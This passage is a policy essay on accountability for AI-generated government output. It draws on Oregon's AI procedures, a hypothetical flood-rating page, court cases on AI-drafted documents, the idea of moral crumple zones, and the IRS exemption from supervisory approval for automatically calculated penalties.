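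For each AI system, agencies must document what people have to review, who may review it and who is responsible for final approval. They need to log individual reviews only "if deemed appropriate", and can often rely on approvals that staff already give, such as sending a document or closing a ticket. For repetitive work, such as extracting text from scanned pages, checking a sample may be enough.

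The state's IT office sees this documentation when an agency proposes a new use of AI, according to the State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Procedure* (2026). An agency that left it out would presumably struggle to get its proposal approved. But Oregon sets no specific consequence for publishing an output without a record that anyone reviewed it. Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) makes agencies accountable for how employees use AI at work but attaches no penalty.

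The April draft, the State of Oregon's *Responsible Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, did not call for agencies to document who was responsible for final approval, so the final text is better in that respect. However, the draft procedure ended by requiring the state's chief information officer to approve higher-risk uses, and the final procedure has no such step.

If the flood agency were in Oregon, the policy would cover only part of its page, because it applies to generative AI and AI agents but not to systems that use only data analytics, statistical modelling or machine learning. Someone would have to take responsibility for the advice that a language model had drafted, but perhaps not for the ratings. However, a reviewer could hardly confirm that "no action needed" was correct without looking at the rating it was based on.

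### Approving one version and publishing another

Oregon does not require approvers to identify which version they approved. Hopkins, a UK public sector practitioner, uses a Florida case, *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, to show what can go wrong in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. A lawyer told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version, but the court received the uncorrected draft.

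The same thing could happen to the flood page. Suppose the analyst changes the county's rating to "elevated" at 8:40. At 9:50 the software collects new readings, including another from the jammed gauge, and rebuilds the page with a rating of "low". The manager presses "release" at ten. If the record contained only their two names, the analyst would be held responsible for the "low" rating even though she had corrected it.

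The agency could prevent this with a hash, a short code that software computes from a file's contents. Changing even one letter changes the code. When the analyst approves the page, the system stores its hash, and at ten o'clock it publishes the file only if the hash matches. This is harder for a page that updates every few minutes, because each update would need a new approval. The agency could keep the approved ratings fixed until the next review and show the latest readings separately.

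The system also has to verify that the named approver gave the approval. Hopkins describes another case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had neither transcribed nor certified them. Opposing counsel compared them with an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and then contacted her. A login would be better evidence of approval than a typed name, as it would have been for the humanities grants.

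### A record for Monday's page

A useful sign-off record would also contain enough about the check for someone to judge it later. For the flood page, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it would help to answer on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Hash of the page as approved at 9:00, with a saved copy | Did residents see the page that staff approved? |
| Names | Analyst for the ratings, manager for the release | Who can explain the rating? |
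| Checks made | Gauge charts for 40 counties; one phone call | Did anyone look at the flooded county's gauge? |
| Left unchecked | Rainfall forecast; advice for 39 counties | Was the error in a part that nobody reviewed? |
| Changes | One rating and its advice | What did the review correct? |
| Time spent | 60 minutes | Was a proper check possible? |
| Power to reject | Analyst can hold the page without the manager's consent; last did so in March | Could she have stopped it? |

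An hour for forty counties is 90 seconds each, and less if the phone call took ten minutes. If the analyst missed a subtle error, the agency would have to consider whether anyone could have found it in that time. Hopkins has another reason for making checking time visible, since a tool may save ten minutes of drafting but add fifteen minutes of checking for an experienced colleague. But the measure is easy to distort. If the manager started asking for at least 45 minutes, the analyst could leave the page open while she did something else.

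Keeping the record also takes time. One extra minute per item is trivial for a weekly page, but for 1,000 river notices a month it would add almost 17 hours to the analyst's 100 hours. For 40,000 notices it would add 667 hours, not including the time spent checking them.

Some evidence suggests that people check more carefully when they are answerable for their work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students expected to have to justify themselves, but an analyst who has approved 200 pages without being asked about any of them might not feel the same pressure. The agency could find out by planting errors before and after it introduced the record.

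### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to a named sign-off is that it may only give the agency someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is the nearest human operator, who takes the blame for an automated system they had limited control over. This protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

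One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in an important tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank. This misled them, and they shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that started the accident, but early headlines blamed human error.

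Aviation has the closest equivalent to a standing sign-off. A US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and Elish points out that the rule has stayed the same for decades while software has taken over much of the flying.

Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the technicians could not have known about the fault, and partly because the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and how people described them, so it can't show how often office workers who sign off on automated outputs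 would be unfairly blamed.

Whether the flood analyst would be a crumple zone depends on what she could see and do. She had the jammed gauge's chart, a phone and the power to change the rating, so if she had ignored the flat line, she would have deserved some of the blame. But if the vendor's update had replaced bad readings with plausible estimates and nobody had told her, she would have approved a page whose error she couldn't see. Under a rule that recorded only her name, everyone would then have questioned the wrong person. Green makes a similar complaint about blaming police officers for a system their chief had chosen.

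The head of the agency is not a better example, even though she knows even less about any single page, because she decides how many analysts there are, which software they use and whether a timer can replace them. Elish objects that blame stops at the operator and misses the people who created the operator's working conditions. If the page was wrong because the analyst was on leave and had no substitute, blaming the head would put responsibility roughly where it belongs. Blaming her would be unfair if the legislature had refused her request for a second analyst. It would also be unfair to make her approve all 40,000 river notices herself, one every 14 seconds of a 160-hour month, and then treat each approval as a considered judgment.

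This makes the fields for time, unchecked items and power to reject more important than they look. An analyst can defend herself with them, because they show what the agency gave her to work with. Oregon's test has no equivalent fields, but it calls for "sufficient" review, so a reviewer without enough time could in principle refuse to approve. A junior employee with a manager waiting may not feel able to.

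Fear of blame could also make people too cautious. An analyst who expected trouble over a false alarm might delay a flood warning to make two more calls. And if the agency published her name, angry residents could find her. The agency could instead publish only her job title and keep her name in a record that auditors and legislators can obtain.

### US tax penalties: approval required, unless nobody was involved

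US tax law has had a sign-off rule for more than twenty years, and courts have tested it repeatedly. Section 6751(b) of the tax code bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from assessing a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the person who decided on it, or a designated higher official, has "personally approved (in writing)" that decision (quoted in Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2021). Congress wanted to stop IRS staff from threatening unjustified penalties to make taxpayers settle. The section exempts a few standard penalties, such as those for late filing, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

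In *Walquist v. Commissioner*, the Tax Court applied this exemption to a penalty for substantially understating tax. Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019) reproduces the opinion. Craig and Maria Walquist had subtracted $87,648 from their 2014 income as a "Remand for Lawful Money Reduction". IRS software compared their return with reports from third parties, calculated that they owed $13,832 in tax, added a 20% penalty of $2,766 and sent them a letter. They didn't reply, and five weeks later the software issued a formal notice without any examiner having reviewed the penalty.

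The court held that the IRS did not need a supervisor's approval, because the statute requires a signature from the supervisor of the "individual making such determination" and no individual had made this one. The judge objected to counting the computer as an individual because the court would then have to decide who supervised it, and he quoted King Lear: "that way madness lies". He added that a penalty no human had reviewed could hardly be used as a bargaining chip.

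But the software's figures were wrong because it hadn't accounted for income the couple had reported on their return. After they went to court, the IRS reduced the tax to $12,220 and the penalty to $2,444, a total reduction of $1,934. The court still fined the Walquists $12,500 for frivolous arguments. The IRS found the software's mistake only after people had looked at the case, though a supervisor might have missed it too. Later in 2019, the U.S. Tax Court applied the exemption to a computer-generated penalty for a company's late return.

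The IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024) keep the exemption from supervisory approval for penalties that software proposes. A penalty loses this exemption if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an employee considers the challenge before the IRS imposes the penalty. In one of the IRS's examples, the penalty stays exempt when a taxpayer writes back only to ask for more time, gets it and then sends nothing further.

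One commenter worried that the IRS could also keep the exemption by ignoring a taxpayer's letter. The IRS replied that its policy of considering evidence fairly should prevent this. It added that if nobody considered the letter, supervisory approval would be "impossible", because no person would have decided to impose the penalty. The duty to get approval therefore begins when an employee does some work on the case.

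The approval itself can also be minimal. Any writing that signifies assent is enough, and the IRS cites rulings that accepted a stamp and a signature on a different page from the penalty. In another case, the Tax Court found the written approval sufficient, so the supervisor did not need to be cross-examined. According to Holland & Knight's *Final Regulations Issued on Penalty Supervisory Approval* (2025), commenters asked for time-stamped electronic signatures after a case called *Lakepoint Land II* raised concerns about backdating. The IRS agreed that this might be good practice but declined to require it.

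### Making the rule cover unreviewed pages

Suppose a state copied section 6751(b) for published material and exempted anything that software released without human involvement. If the flood agency kept its analyst, her manager would have to sign every page, and the agency would risk a lawsuit over a missing signature. It could avoid both by setting the timer to publish without her, so the rule would reward the agency for removing her.

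The tax rule doesn't prove that agencies would respond this way. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), which represents taxpayers from inside the IRS, reports that the agency imposes penalties electronically in the "significant majority" of cases because it is easier. The IRS might well do so even if software-generated penalties needed a signature, since software is cheap. The exemption also made more sense for tax than it would for a flood page, because software doesn't bargain with taxpayers but does get river levels wrong. Even for tax, a post on Tax Notes criticizes the exemption, arguing that poor taxpayers have no practical way to challenge automatic penalties and that Congress should amend the law.

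A sign-off rule for publications could avoid the problem by applying to everything an agency publishes, whether or not a person worked on it. If nobody reviewed a page, the record would have to name the official who authorised its release without review, and the page would have to disclose the lack of review to readers. Oregon partly does this. The state's *Artificial Intelligence* page tells employees that a human must always review AI output, so publishing on a timer without review would breach the rule rather than be exempt from it, at least for text from a language model.

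The EU's AI Act creates the opposite incentive, because an agency that drops human review of AI-generated text on matters of public interest has to label the text. Signatories to the European Commission's (2026) code of practice promise to have policies for human review of text before publication and to make sure that a "natural or legal person" holds editorial responsibility, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A legal person can be an organisation, so the agency could accept responsibility in its own name without identifying anyone who had read the text.

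### Owners, samples and labels

An agency that publishes too much to sign off each item could name someone to answer for the whole system. Under its *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026), the State of Oregon requires a short public disclosure for AI uses with a public audience. The disclosure must identify the system owner, any vendor and the model version, and include a dated log of notable changes. It must also describe where people oversee the system, how the system performed in tests and what would make the agency switch it off or go back to an earlier version.

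A disclosure naming the system's owner suits the river notices and automatic earthquake notices better than a signature on each one. The owner can change the software, pause it or ask for more reviewers, so she is less likely to be blamed for failures she couldn't control. She would probably have to investigate to explain why a particular notice was wrong. The disclosure could also go out of date, or name a department instead of a person, which Oregon's wording doesn't clearly rule out.

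The owner would be more accountable if the agency published an error rate. Suppose an analyst spends 20 hours rechecking a random 200 of the month's 40,000 notices and finds one wrong rating. The estimate is 0.5%, or 200 wrong notices, but the true number could reasonably be from about five to 1,100. If she found 12 errors in the 2,400 notices she checked over a year, the plausible range would narrow to between 0.26% and 0.87%, which is precise enough for a legislator to notice if the software became much worse. Oregon allows sampling for repetitive work but doesn't tell agencies to publish the results. Sampling also does little for a family that relied on one of the 39,800 notices the analyst didn't check that month.

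A label would at least warn readers. The State of Oregon's *User disclosure mechanism* (2026) suggests wording such as "AI-assisted draft. Reviewed by staff." and "Generated with AI and edited by [team/role]." It requires disclosure on external content, although the state's web page for employees only recommends it for external documents. Both labels tell readers that somebody looked at the text. That is reassuring but hard to verify, and neither label would be true of a page that the timer had released.

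The flood agency could have its system write the label from the sign-off record. If an approval matched the file, the page would show "An analyst checked these ratings at 9:00 today." If none did, it would show "Nobody has checked today's ratings. Call your county before relying on them." Some readers would ignore the warning, and the counties would get more calls. But the agency could no longer let readers think somebody had checked the page when the analyst was away that morning.
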